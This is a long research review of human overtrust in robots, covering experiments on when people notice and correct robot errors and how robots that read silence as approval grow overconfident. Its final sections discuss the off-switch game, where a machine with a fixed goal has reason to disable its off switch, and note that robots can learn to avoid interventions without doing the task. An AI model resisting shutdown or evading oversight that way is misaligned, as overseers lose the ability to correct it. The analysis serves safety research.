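When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, expectations rose about as much as if it had never failed. After two more successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. One person who had seen the marker mistake wrote that the error "has been resolved".

Betting on the robot was reasonable by then. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees one failure and two successes should put the chance of another success at about 60%, which is better than even. But that isn't a strong record, and the people whose first video ended in failure still averaged 3.88 out of 5. The average was 4.58 for those whose first video ended in success, so the failure had a small effect.

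The betting rules also made some errors look harmless. In one video, the robot threw away the thermos and then the bottle, and expectations rose by 1.93 points, more than after any other video. This was reasonable for a bettor, because the bet paid out if the bottle reached the trash, even though the thermos was there too. In a home, a later success often does not undo the first error, as when a robot hands someone the wrong tablet and then the right one.

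Violette and colleagues also point out that in real use, unlike in the study, a person in the room might stop the robot as soon as it grabbed the stapler and never see it recover. People who step in early may therefore think less of a robot than people who let it continue, even if the robot is equally good in both cases.

### When people have a task of their own

A mistake may seem worse to someone whose own work it disrupts. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people took turns with a robot to solve tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill a printed outline. At set points, the robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a small triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. The 36 people who saw all three failures ranked the wrong placement and the failed grip about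 equally severe, and both more severe than freezing.

In both experiments, people forgave a robot that paused and then finished the job. The puzzle robot started moving again and placed its piece, and expectations rose when the arm in the video froze and then finished. In the betting results, freezing did more harm than any of the mistakes when the arm froze and then gave up.

They do disagree about mistakes. One puzzle participant explained that a misplaced piece can cause problems later, which gave the players, unlike the video viewers, a reason to care. The players had also studied each outline for a minute, which should have helped them notice a triangle in a parallelogram's place. Even so, one of them said the wrong placement "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". This person noticed that something did not fit and blamed their own reading of the puzzle. It is only one comment,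 but it describes how someone starts to give up a correct judgement because of a robot's mistake.

People whose job is to catch errors do much better. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Yale in which 60 people supervised a robot arm that put shapes into holes of the matching colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time, and they expected a bonus for each success. In half of its planned failures, the arm aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether. Participants failed to correct 2.8% of the errors when the robot was usually right and 11.3% when it was usually wrong.

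The researchers had expected the opposite, because overtrust would lead people to miss more errors by the better robot. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the result, because the poor robot needed correcting in 48 of its 64 attempts and the good one in 16.

These supervisors caught most errors, but late. When the poor robot took its normal, efficient path, people let it complete about 95% of the movement on average before they took hold of it. They let the good robot complete about 86%. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) later analyzed data from 120 people doing the same task and found that early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data. Their model predicted the timing of corrections better when they left out the arm's distance from the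 correct hole. They infer that people respond more to how the robot is moving, such as whether its path is direct, than to how far it still has to go.

If so, a robot that moves smoothly towards a wrong target close to the right one gives people little reason to step in. Inexperienced supervisors in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stopping or making no progress, and a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong target shows neither. Waiting was harmless in the Yale task, because a shape held above the wrong hole can still go into the right one. It can do harm when the robot's next action can't be undone, such as pouring hot water over tea leaves.

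The delay depends on when the error becomes visible. People said "stop" after 5.1 seconds on average when Krüger and colleagues' robot picked up the wrong object, and after 15.2 seconds when it picked up the right object but headed for the wrong plate. The analysis appears to include 128 of the 132 errors, so people seem to have missed very few. But the researchers had chosen the requests and told everyone to listen and watch for errors.

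### Robot eyes that point the wrong way

A robot could give people more time by showing where it is about to go. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) tested this with an industrial arm that moved towards one of six coloured squares on a table. The 42 participants had to predict which square it would go to and select it on a tablet as quickly as they could. Predicting early gave them more time for the memory task that followed.

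The robot had a display above the arm. It showed a pair of simple eyes to 14 people, showed arrows to another 14, and stayed black for the other 14. The eyes or arrows turned to the target square one second before the arm moved, followed the arm briefly, and then turned back to the target. In the second of three blocks of trials, the researchers added two trials in which the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square, for example to the cyan square while the arm went to the yellow one.

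People who saw the eyes took 2.9 seconds on average to first look at the correct square, while those who saw a black display took 3.3 seconds. This difference was reliable in the first and third blocks. But the people who saw the eyes did not select the square reliably sooner. Some participants said they could not tell whether the eyes meant the front or back row, and Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch think people looked at the correct square early and then waited for the arm to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues had the same impression of their participants.

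Only 9 of the 28 people who had eyes or arrows noticed when these signals were wrong about where the robot was going. Most of the 28 said they had used the signals only sometimes or never, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the display just once or twice per trial. Some were still looking at the tablet when the eyes first turned to the target. Meanwhile, 11 of the 42 participants reported a fault in the arm's movement, mistaking its accurate but sometimes curved path for an error.

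Unexpectedly, reported trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, then rose after the second, which had two, and again after the third. This isn't evidence that failures made people trust the robot, because trust also rose in the group with the black display, who had seen no wrong signals. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that the curved movements put people off until they got used to them. One participant suggested that the robot was "faking" a movement towards wrong squares before choosing the right one. With 14 people in each group, the wrong signals could have slowed the recovery of trust slightly without the researchers detecting it, but most people never saw the errors, so they can't have lost trust because of them.

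These errors also differ from making tea instead of coffee. The arm always went where it was programmed to go, and no participant preferred one square to another, so participants had no wrong goal to object to. The experiment still shows that signaling a robot's intention may not help people who are busy with something else. Ignoring the display also had an advantage, because the false signals did not make predictions measurably slower or less accurate. If a kitchen robot looked at the coffee while reaching for the tea, a person watching its hand would be better off than one relying on its eyes.

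### What a test with a hidden goal would need

None of these participants had chosen the goal. Those who bet on the robot read about its task on a screen, and the thermos wasn't theirs. A woman who wants coffee doesn't have to remember a task description, and she will have to drink whatever the robot makes, so she would probably notice the tea tin sooner than many viewers noticed the thermos. But she would be less watchful than the supervisors at Yale, because nobody has asked her to look for errors and she may be busy packing a bag.

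To find out what she would do, researchers would need participants who want something, and they would need to record what each person wants before the robot moves. They could ask about favourite drinks in a long questionnaire a week earlier, then have each person privately choose a drink on arrival. The robot would guess the choice from ambiguous cues and start making a drink that the participant would actually get. It would make the right drink for one group, smoothly make the wrong one for a second, and make the right one clumsily for a third. The researchers would show everyone how to stop the robot without suggesting that it might be wrong.

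Afterwards, the researchers would ask what the person had wanted. If someone had recorded coffee but accepted tea, answering "coffee" would mean they had noticed the error too late or let it pass, while answering "tea" might mean they had given up a correct judgement. The answers from the group that got the right drink would show how often people change their minds without a robot error.

If 40% of people let one kind of error pass and 60% let another pass, such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also test people alone. In Stiber and colleagues' study of a hallway coffee robot, groups said something informative about 96% of the errors, while people on their own did so for 15%.

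No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done all of this, but several come close. The hallway robot served people drinks they had chosen themselves, but it was never programmed to make the wrong one. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), participants told a robot which objects to pack in which boxes, in any way and order they chose. They also built a bench with its help, asking for pipes in any words that included the colour. In the bench task, the planned errors came after at least three requests, so people had time to learn what to expect. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) kept a robot's method of guessing the same and varied only how it displayed or spoke its guess. People and robot settled on the same target faster when the guess was clearer, so a hidden-goal experiment could test whether announcing "I'm making tea" is enough to prompt a correction.

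The closest study is *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), in which a robot helped people steer an arm by guessing which object they were heading for. In one task, the target was an object the robot did not know about, placed between two that it did. The robot always assigned high confidence to one of the wrong objects, and people did significantly better without help. One user complained that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". But the error was hard to miss, because the robot kept pulling the arm away from where people were steering it. The woman in the kitchen isn't holding the robot's arm, so she wouldn't feel that resistance.

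## Cases in which people grew wary or stepped in

In several experiments, robots' errors strongly affected what people did, which would be surprising if people had a general tendency to overtrust robots. The clearest case is a robot that people wear on their arm, because they can feel it fail.

### A gripper that stops too soon

In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025) strapped a two-pronged gripper to the left arms of nine people, whose average age was 23. A motor closes the gripper, but the wearer can also close it by bending their wrist back. Participants believed the gripper obeyed their voice, but a researcher pressed a button whenever they said "open" or "close".

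Each person moved nine foam blocks between small platforms in each of nine rounds, for 81 grasps in all. They were timed and told to be quick without dropping anything. The gripper worked properly in the first three rounds. In each of the next three, it failed on four of the nine blocks, stopping after the motor made only 20% to 60% of the movement needed for a secure grip. It worked properly again in the last three.

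In these errors, the gripper responded to the right command and began to close on the right block, which the wearer had chosen by placing the gripper around it. The failure was a slip in carrying out the command rather than a mistake about what the wearer intended. Wearable grippers can also open or close when the wearer doesn't want them to, but Chang and colleagues left such errors for later work.

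While the gripper worked, participants kept their wrists still. When it stopped short, they waited for the motor to finish, then bent their wrists to close the gripper the rest of the way. They dropped one block or fewer per round on average, and the errors did not significantly increase drops. Since each faulty round had four bad grasps, participants must have kept hold of the block in at least three of them on average. Nine participants may be too few to detect a small increase in drops, but they are enough to rule out a general failure to step in.

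Participants' trust in the gripper averaged 69% after they watched a demonstration and 86% after they first used it, and all nine ratings went up. Trust fell significantly in the faulty rounds, although participants finished the task at about the same speed and did not find it significantly harder. Trust returned to its earlier level once the errors stopped.

Participants were therefore wary for about as long as the gripper was unreliable. Their trust may have recovered too quickly, since they did not know why the errors had stopped, but this did little harm because they could rescue the next failed grasp just as easily. Even after trust had recovered, their force on the handle rose faster at the start of each transfer than it had before the errors. They may have stayed ready to step in, though practice could also explain the faster rise.

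These errors were easy to correct because participants could feel through the handle how firmly the gripper was holding the block, knew which block they wanted to move, and only had to make a small movement with a hand that was already in place. The cost of checking, *c*, was therefore close to zero, which makes checking worthwhile even when an error would do little harm. What people felt also seems to have outweighed a misleading light on the table, which came on when the robot had finished its grasp, even if the grasp had failed.

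Some participants spoke louder or moved closer to the microphone during the errors because they thought their own voice was partly to blame. Such self-blame can stop a person from correcting a robot's error, but it did not matter here because a loose grip needs the same wrist movement whoever caused it.

However, the researchers had warned everyone that the device might malfunction, then demonstrated an error and how to recover from it. The errors were also far more frequent than they would be in a good product. Chang and colleagues cite estimates that people make 4,000 to 7,000 grasps a day. If a gripper failed once in a hundred grasps, its wearer would still have to step in 40 to 70 times a day, but would be less prepared each time. Touch also reveals only some errors. A firm grip on the wrong object may feel just like a firm grip on the right one.

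### Drivers who can take back control

Earlier experiments let people step in a different way, by taking over the steering. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people guide a robot through a slalom course. Participants could let the robot drive itself or steer it with some automatic protection against collisions. By design, the robot sometimes turned the wrong way. When its reliability dropped, people's trust changed, as did when and how often they switched between the two modes.

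A follow-up by Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust both during and after the drive. Early drops in reliability reduced trust during the drive, but the questionnaire at the end did not show this loss. Trust was also slow to change. Many of the experiments on following robots measured trust only at the end, so they may have missed people's earlier doubts.

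Some participants could also see how confident the robot was. This changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, but not how much they trusted it. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, her slides on the work, Yanco describes the new division as better. People may therefore be able to step in at better moments without trusting the robot any less. The information also gave participants more work and made them switch modes more often, so Yanco recommends showing it only when the robot is failing. Age could explain part of the difference between the groups, because the 16 people who received the information were about 22 on average and the 12 who did not were about 37.

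According to the project's summary, which Grantome reproduces, operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation. If the same is true at home, people may trust a robot most when they are least able to catch its errors.

People may follow a robot's directions even when they can easily overrule it. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) had 12 people walk beside a small robot and drive it through a maze of arrows taped to a tarp, while a tablet on the robot displayed directions. Participants controlled every turn, and the mazes were simple enough to solve without help, yet they ignored only 38 of the 514 directions (7%). This figure somewhat understates how independent they were, because the robot adjusted its directions to suit anyone who left the route.

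The robot gave good directions in the first run, then sent people on a long detour in one run and to a dead end in another. Five of the six people who got the dead end first followed the robot all the way. People seemed readier to leave the route during the detour, which surprised the researchers. They think this is because the detour first led away from the centre of the maze, where participants had to finish, while the route to the dead end first led towards it. This would fit with people objecting when a robot visibly moves away from their goal. But with only 12 participants, neither the drop in trust nor the increase in ignored directions was statistically significant.

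Far more people gave up on the robot in Georgia Tech's online survival maze, where about half of those it had guided badly declined its help in the second round. Of the 29 who declined, 25 said the robot had performed poorly, according to an earlier report on the experiment, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Only 10 of the 60 badly guided people used the robot again without saying they trusted it, compared with 20 of 60 in the version with a cash bonus. Being asked before each round whether they wanted the robot may have helped people act on their doubts. In the arrow maze, people could ignore the robot at any junction, but nothing prompted them to consider doing so.

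People can grow wary of a robot even when it is working well. One of Mason and colleagues' participants went the wrong way while concentrating on the driving, then gave the robot low trust ratings for heading in the wrong direction, although it was recommending the most efficient route. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, found that people judge a robot's reliability before they have seen enough evidence. This can lead them to give up on a good robot as easily as to rely on a bad one.

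### A robot that interrupts and argues badly

Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, lost much of its influence over people when it began to behave badly in conversation, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2026. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men in the experiment each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening to half of the men, but stayed motionless with the rest while following the same script.

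Each man had three rounds with the robot, Pepper. Each round consisted of four minutes of small talk and then two decisions. In one, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

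The researchers measured Pepper's influence by how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion. This influence fell by more than half once Pepper began making errors, and reported trust fell too. Accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive version fell faster and further, while Drexel University describes a sharp fall for both versions. Ayaz and colleagues, who ran the study, write that errors damaged both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. It is safer to conclude that both versions lost considerable trust and influence.

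Expressiveness made a clearer difference to how people processed the errors. When the expressive robot misbehaved, a sensor on the forehead showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what others intend. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. People with the motionless robot did not show this pattern.

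Levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, rose in participants' saliva during the errors. People with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers conclude that people treat an expressive robot's error as a social violation, like rudeness from another person, and a motionless robot's error as a technical fault. On their account, oxytocin acts as a warning signal in this situation.

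Stress is another possible explanation for the hormone result. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* notes that several studies have linked stress to higher oxytocin, and even being in an unfamiliar laboratory may raise it. In the PARO experiment, oxytocin fell in people who interacted with the robot, and those with lower levels were more willing to meet it again. A robot that keeps interrupting is presumably a little stressful, so oxytocin may have risen because people were annoyed. The sequence from brain activity to hormone to trust to behaviour also comes from exploratory analyses, with about 25 young men in each group.

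Pepper may also have lost influence simply because its arguments were worse in the third round, and a bad argument should persuade fewer people even if they trust the speaker completely. The bad round always came last, so tiredness could also have contributed. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a group in which Pepper kept interrupting people but gave good reasons for its choices, and another in which it behaved well throughout.

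Interrupting someone is also rude by definition, so the experiment can't show that people would see a social violation if an expressive robot made tea instead of coffee. An older result suggests that they might forgive the mistake. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study of BERT2, a humanoid assistant, which found that people were likely to trust an expressive assistant more even if it made mistakes. The study also suggested that people may lie to a humanlike robot to avoid hurting its feelings. This could make an expressive robot harder to correct, because people who notice its errors may be too polite to mention them.

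### Why people might doubt a humanoid in conversation but follow it in a fire

Human likeness seems to have had the opposite effect in UC Merced's virtual emergencies, where 69% of people followed a humanoid towards danger and 49% followed a less human-looking robot. The results may not conflict, because the Pepper experiment measured how much influence a robot lost, while the UC Merced figures show how much it kept. For example, if 95% of people would have followed a humanoid that had never got lost, and 60% would have followed the other robot, the humanoid lost more followers through its errors but still kept more. Nobody knows whether this happened, because every robot that gave directions in the emergency had already got lost.

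If the difference is real, stress could explain it, since the UC Merced participants were facing flames or gunfire and the men with Pepper were discussing paintings. But calm people also defer to bad robots. Most visitors to the Hertfordshire house poured orange juice into a plant when a robot asked them to, though there was no emergency. The source of the stress may matter more than the amount, since stressed people in the research Setionago described became defensive only towards whoever was causing the pressure. Pepper caused the men's annoyance, while the robot in the fire was offering a way out.

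The type of error could also explain some of the difference. Pepper gave bad reasons with the advice they were meant to support, so people could reject both at once. The UC Merced robot's early errors came before its advice, and admitting them was more polite than interrupting. But its directions during the emergency were also visibly bad, and most people still followed them.

Time to reflect is not enough by itself to make people wary of a robot. Participants in the drone experiments had no time limit, yet they reversed most of the answers that the robot disagreed with. The robot only gave advice, so this result also counts against the idea that people follow robots that guide them but resist robots that advise them.

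People ranking paintings know which ones they like and can tell when an argument makes no sense, whereas the drone participants had almost nothing to check the robot against. The table compares the experiments by how well participants could check the robot and how hard it was to refuse it.

| Situation | What could show that the robot was wrong | How a person could refuse or correct it | Result |
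|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable gripper | A loose grip, felt in the hand | Bend the wrist | People rescued at least three in four failed grasps |
| Pepper's advice | Reasons that made no sense | Keep their own choice | Its influence fell by more than half |
| Online survival maze | A first round without reaching the exit in time | Decline the robot when asked | About half stopped using it |
| Drone task | Almost nothing | Keep their own answer | People reversed 58% to 67% of answers after disagreement |
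| Virtual fire and shooting | Flames or gunfire, and nearby exits | Leave the robot and find their own way | 59% followed it towards danger |

People stepped in or pulled back most when they had their own evidence of the error and an easy way to act on it. In the drone task, people could easily refuse but lacked that evidence. People in the virtual emergencies had it, but acting on it meant abandoning a companion and choosing a route within seconds. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results but that nobody has tested directly.

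Once the woman in the kitchen sees the tea tin, she has good evidence that the robot is wrong, and she can correct it with a word. But the robot makes the tea unless she steps in, whereas the participants Pepper advised could keep their own choice by doing nothing.

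## What a robot concludes when nobody objects

If the woman in the kitchen says nothing while the robot makes tea, she misses one cup of coffee. She may miss more if the robot learns from her reactions, because some learning methods treat silence as approval. How wrong the robot's conclusion is depends on how often she would object to a wrong drink, which the robot's designers have to assume or estimate.

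### Learning from a push

A robot can learn what someone wants from physical corrections. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues describe a robot that carries a mug so high above the table that the mug would break if it slipped. A person pushes the robot's arm down. Many robots give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot instead treats the push as evidence that its goal was wrong.

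The robot scores each possible path on features such as the mug's height, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The person knows the right weights, but the robot doesn't. When someone pushes, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants. It then updates its weights:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *α* × [*Φ*(wanted path) − *Φ*(planned path)]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *Φ* for a path's total on each feature, and *α* for how much the robot learns from one push. If the path the person wants stays closer to the table, the robot puts more weight on staying close to the table and replans the rest of the movement. The rule assumes that people are more likely to give a push the more it improves the movement by their own standards.

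Ten people with technical backgrounds pushed on a robot arm to correct it as it tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. One version of the robot learned from the pushes, and the other resumed its old path. People pushed the learning version less hard and for less time, and it did the tasks better. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other version, but found it no more predictable. The researchers had shown everyone the wrong and right paths beforehand and told them to correct the robot, so the study shows what a robot can learn from people who already know about its error.

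A robot can also learn the wrong thing from a push. Someone who pulls a mug down may accidentally pull it towards themselves, and the robot may learn that they want it close. In simulations, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reduced this problem by updating only the weight of the feature that had changed most. A clumsy simulated person then had to correct the robot at 3.6 points in the movement on average, instead of 5.2. The robot can still learn only about the features its designers have given it, so if these are speed and height, it can't learn from a push that the woman wants coffee.

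When nobody pushes, the wanted path and the planned path are the same, so this rule leaves the weights unchanged and does not treat silence as approval. The rule approximates a more exact calculation, in which the robot multiplies its belief in each possible goal by the probability that the person would act as they did if that were the goal. People are more likely to do nothing when the robot is already doing what they want, so in the exact calculation each moment without a push counts as evidence for the robot's current goal.

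### Silence as approval

Some researchers want robots to learn from the fact that nobody intervened. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, imagine training a household robot to load a dishwasher. They argue that when the owner chooses not to intervene, the robot's actions "were already good enough", and that most methods waste this signal. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method, is based on a similar assumption. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this method counts situations without an intervention as good. It counts situations as bad from shortly before a person takes over until shortly before they hand back control.

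Korkmaz and Bıyık also model why people intervene. In their example, someone is more likely to step in when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more could go wrong. Their formula is:

chance of intervening = *N*(value of the person's own action − value they expect from the robot's action − *c*)

*N* is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. Overtrust affects the middle term, so it can change how often the woman steps in even when the robot does exactly the same thing. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to her, tea is worth −10, and *c* is 2. If she thinks the robot has a 60% chance of making coffee, she expects a value of 2 from it and is almost certain to step in. If she thinks the chance is 95%, she expects 9 and steps in only 16% of the time.

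The method estimates people's expectations from the data, so in principle it could account for overtrust. But the simulated people's expectations came from a model trained on the robot's actual behaviour, so their trust was roughly calibrated. The simulations therefore can't show how well the method works when someone expects too much of the robot.

People stay silent for many reasons. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, some trainers give no feedback when an action is correct, while others give none when it is incorrect. Silence can also mean that someone has given up. Stiber and colleagues found that when the hallway coffee robot made several errors, people disengaged in 46% of interactions, for example by looking at their phones or walking away, although people physically helped in 69%.

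*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues that a person's choice of feedback is itself informative. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or talk to it, which suggests that switching it off was the better response. The same reasoning applies to silence only if the person noticed the error and knew they could object.

Even people who object may do so late. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people took over from a robot after its progress had stalled or reversed for several steps, and that the quality of its latest action hardly predicted when they would step in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that a robot corrected late may learn to recover from a large error but not to avoid it. If the robot also treats everything it did before the intervention as approved, it learns that the actions that began the error were acceptable.

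One response is to draw a weaker conclusion from silence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people to test the assumption that people see a robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene. On this assumption, an early uncorrected moment is better than a later one but not necessarily good. This avoids treating silence as approval, but the robot can't make the comparison if the woman never objects.

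The timing of a correction can also help a robot infer a person's goal. Wang and colleagues start with all goals equally likely, then make each goal's probability proportional to the chance that someone with that goal would have intervened at that moment. This helped a robot guess early where a correction was heading, but did little to refine its estimate of the exact goal.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that when interventions carry little information, a robot can learn to avoid them without doing the task. An overtrusting user makes this easy, because the robot only has to avoid the errors the user notices.

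The Yale supervision experiment doesn't settle whether people miss more errors by a good robot or a poor one, because its published figures conflict. If people had missed 11.3% of the poor robot's 48 errors, as Wang and colleagues reported, about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts would have been errors, but the published figure is 4.1%. The numbers fit much better if the labels of two measures were swapped. People would then have missed about 7% of the good robot's errors and 4% of the poor one's, which reverses the reported result and is what we would expect if people overtrusted the good robot. Until the researchers clarify this, it isn't safe to design a robot around either result.

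### The tea and coffee example in numbers

The following example is illustrative. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how much a robot can misread silence.

Suppose the robot's guess about which drink the woman wants is right with probability 0.6, so *p*, the chance that it is wrong, is 0.4. Let *s* be the share of wrong actions that she stops, and assume that she never stops a right one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the robot is right after she has stayed silent is:

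(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − *s*)]

The robot's designers assume that *s*, the chance that the person stops a wrong action, is 0.9. In 100 tasks, the robot would guess right 60 times and wrong 40 times, and the person would stop 36 of the wrong actions. She would stay silent in the other 64 tasks, and the robot would be right in 60 of them. One silence therefore raises the robot's confidence in its guess from 60% to 94%.

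But suppose she trusts the robot too much and stops only 40% of its wrong actions. She stops 16 of the 40 and lets 24 pass. She stays silent 84 times, and the robot is right in 60 of those cases, or 71%. The robot still calculates 94% because it uses the wrong value of *s*.

| | User stops 90% of wrong actions | User stops 40% of wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the robot is right after one silence | 94% | 71% |
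| Chance the robot is right after two silences | 99% | 81% |
| Tasks in which it carries out a wrong goal, with one chance to object | 4% | 24% |

The second silence concerns the same goal. For example, the robot takes out the tea tin and she says nothing, then it starts to pour the water and she still says nothing. The new figures come from replacing (1 − *s*) with (1 − *s*)² in the formula. This assumes that the two silences are independent, which means that if tea is wrong, her silence about the tin doesn't change how likely she is to stay silent about the pouring.

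That is often unrealistic. If she is on the phone the whole time, or has decided that the robot knows best, she will stay quiet the second time for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, the second silence adds no information and the correct figure stays at 71%, while the robot's confidence rises to 99%. Repeated silence from one inattentive person can therefore make a robot almost certain of a goal that nobody has checked.

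The stopping rate, *s*, can be estimated only roughly from experiments, and no experiment shows how often a household robot would guess the wrong drink. Since 42% of viewers accepted the thermos as a success, at most about 58% would have had a reason to stop the robot, but supervisors told to watch for errors caught nearly all of them. A stopping rate of 40% is plausible for an error that is easy to excuse, but nobody has measured the rate for a robot making the wrong drink.

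### The off-switch game

The robot could announce its plan and wait for permission instead of acting and interpreting her silence. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot has a reason to do this. They were concerned that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once someone turns it off.

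In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much its planned action is worth to her (*U*). It can act at once, which gives her *U*, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it, which gives her *U*, or switch the robot off, which gives her 0.

Let *π*(*U*) be the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The gain from waiting is:

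Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the average value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options. If the person is perfectly rational, she allows every action that helps her and stops every action that harms her. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her. The robot therefore has no reason to resist the off switch.

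A robot that is certain of *U* learns nothing from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for it is the best choice for such a robot only if she never makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot should not wait. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be certain and wrong, and the researchers warn that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct".

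They also consider a person who makes occasional errors, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more errors. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting becomes:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how steeply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it equally often but at random.

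An overtrusting person who allows everything has a slope of zero. If the robot expects its action to help, she also never overrules it, so both terms are zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the robot expects the action to do harm, waiting is worse than switching itself off, because she would let the action go ahead.

This model of human error doesn't cover every overtrusting user. For any value of *β*, the formula implies that a person stops a harmful action more than half of the time. It can't describe the woman who stops only 40% of wrong drinks, because her errors are biased towards letting the robot continue. A designer who allowed only for random errors would still overestimate how often she objects.

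### What waiting for approval is worth

Overtrust reduces the benefit of waiting because the user stops fewer wrong actions. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose a right action is worth +10, a wrong one −10 and a stopped one 0. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the user stops a share *s* of the wrong actions, the average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *s*) × 10.

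| Wrong actions the user stops | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The gain is 10 × *p* × *s*, because waiting helps only when the robot is wrong and the user stops it. If she approves everything, asking her gives the same result as not asking, but takes longer and looks safer. Someone reviewing the robot's records would see that she approved every drink.

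These values assume that she never stops a right action. The Yale supervisors corrected 2% of the poor robot's right actions and 10% of the good one's. If she stops 10% of right actions, waiting is better than acting at once only if she also stops more than 15% of wrong ones, so with a user who approves nearly every error, waiting can be slightly worse than not asking. The payoffs are also assumptions. If the robot were laying out heart tablets, a wrong action might do far more harm than a right one does good, and waiting would be worthwhile even if the user stopped only a few errors.

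Misreading silence also affects whether the robot asks again. If the user stops 40% of wrong actions, a robot that assumes *s* is 0.9 at first overestimates the gain from asking, at 3.6 instead of 1.6. After two silences about the same goal, it estimates that its chance of being wrong is under 1% and that asking a third time would gain 0.06. The true gain is 0.77 if the silences were independent. If the delay and annoyance of asking take away half a point, the robot will stop asking when it should continue, because the user's overtrust has made it overconfident.

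### People who can't see what the robot knows

Later versions of the off-switch game make the person more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human irrationality and any belief the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The analysis can therefore cover a user whose errors lean towards approval, but someone still has to specify the pattern of errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also model a person with limited rationality, and confirm that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

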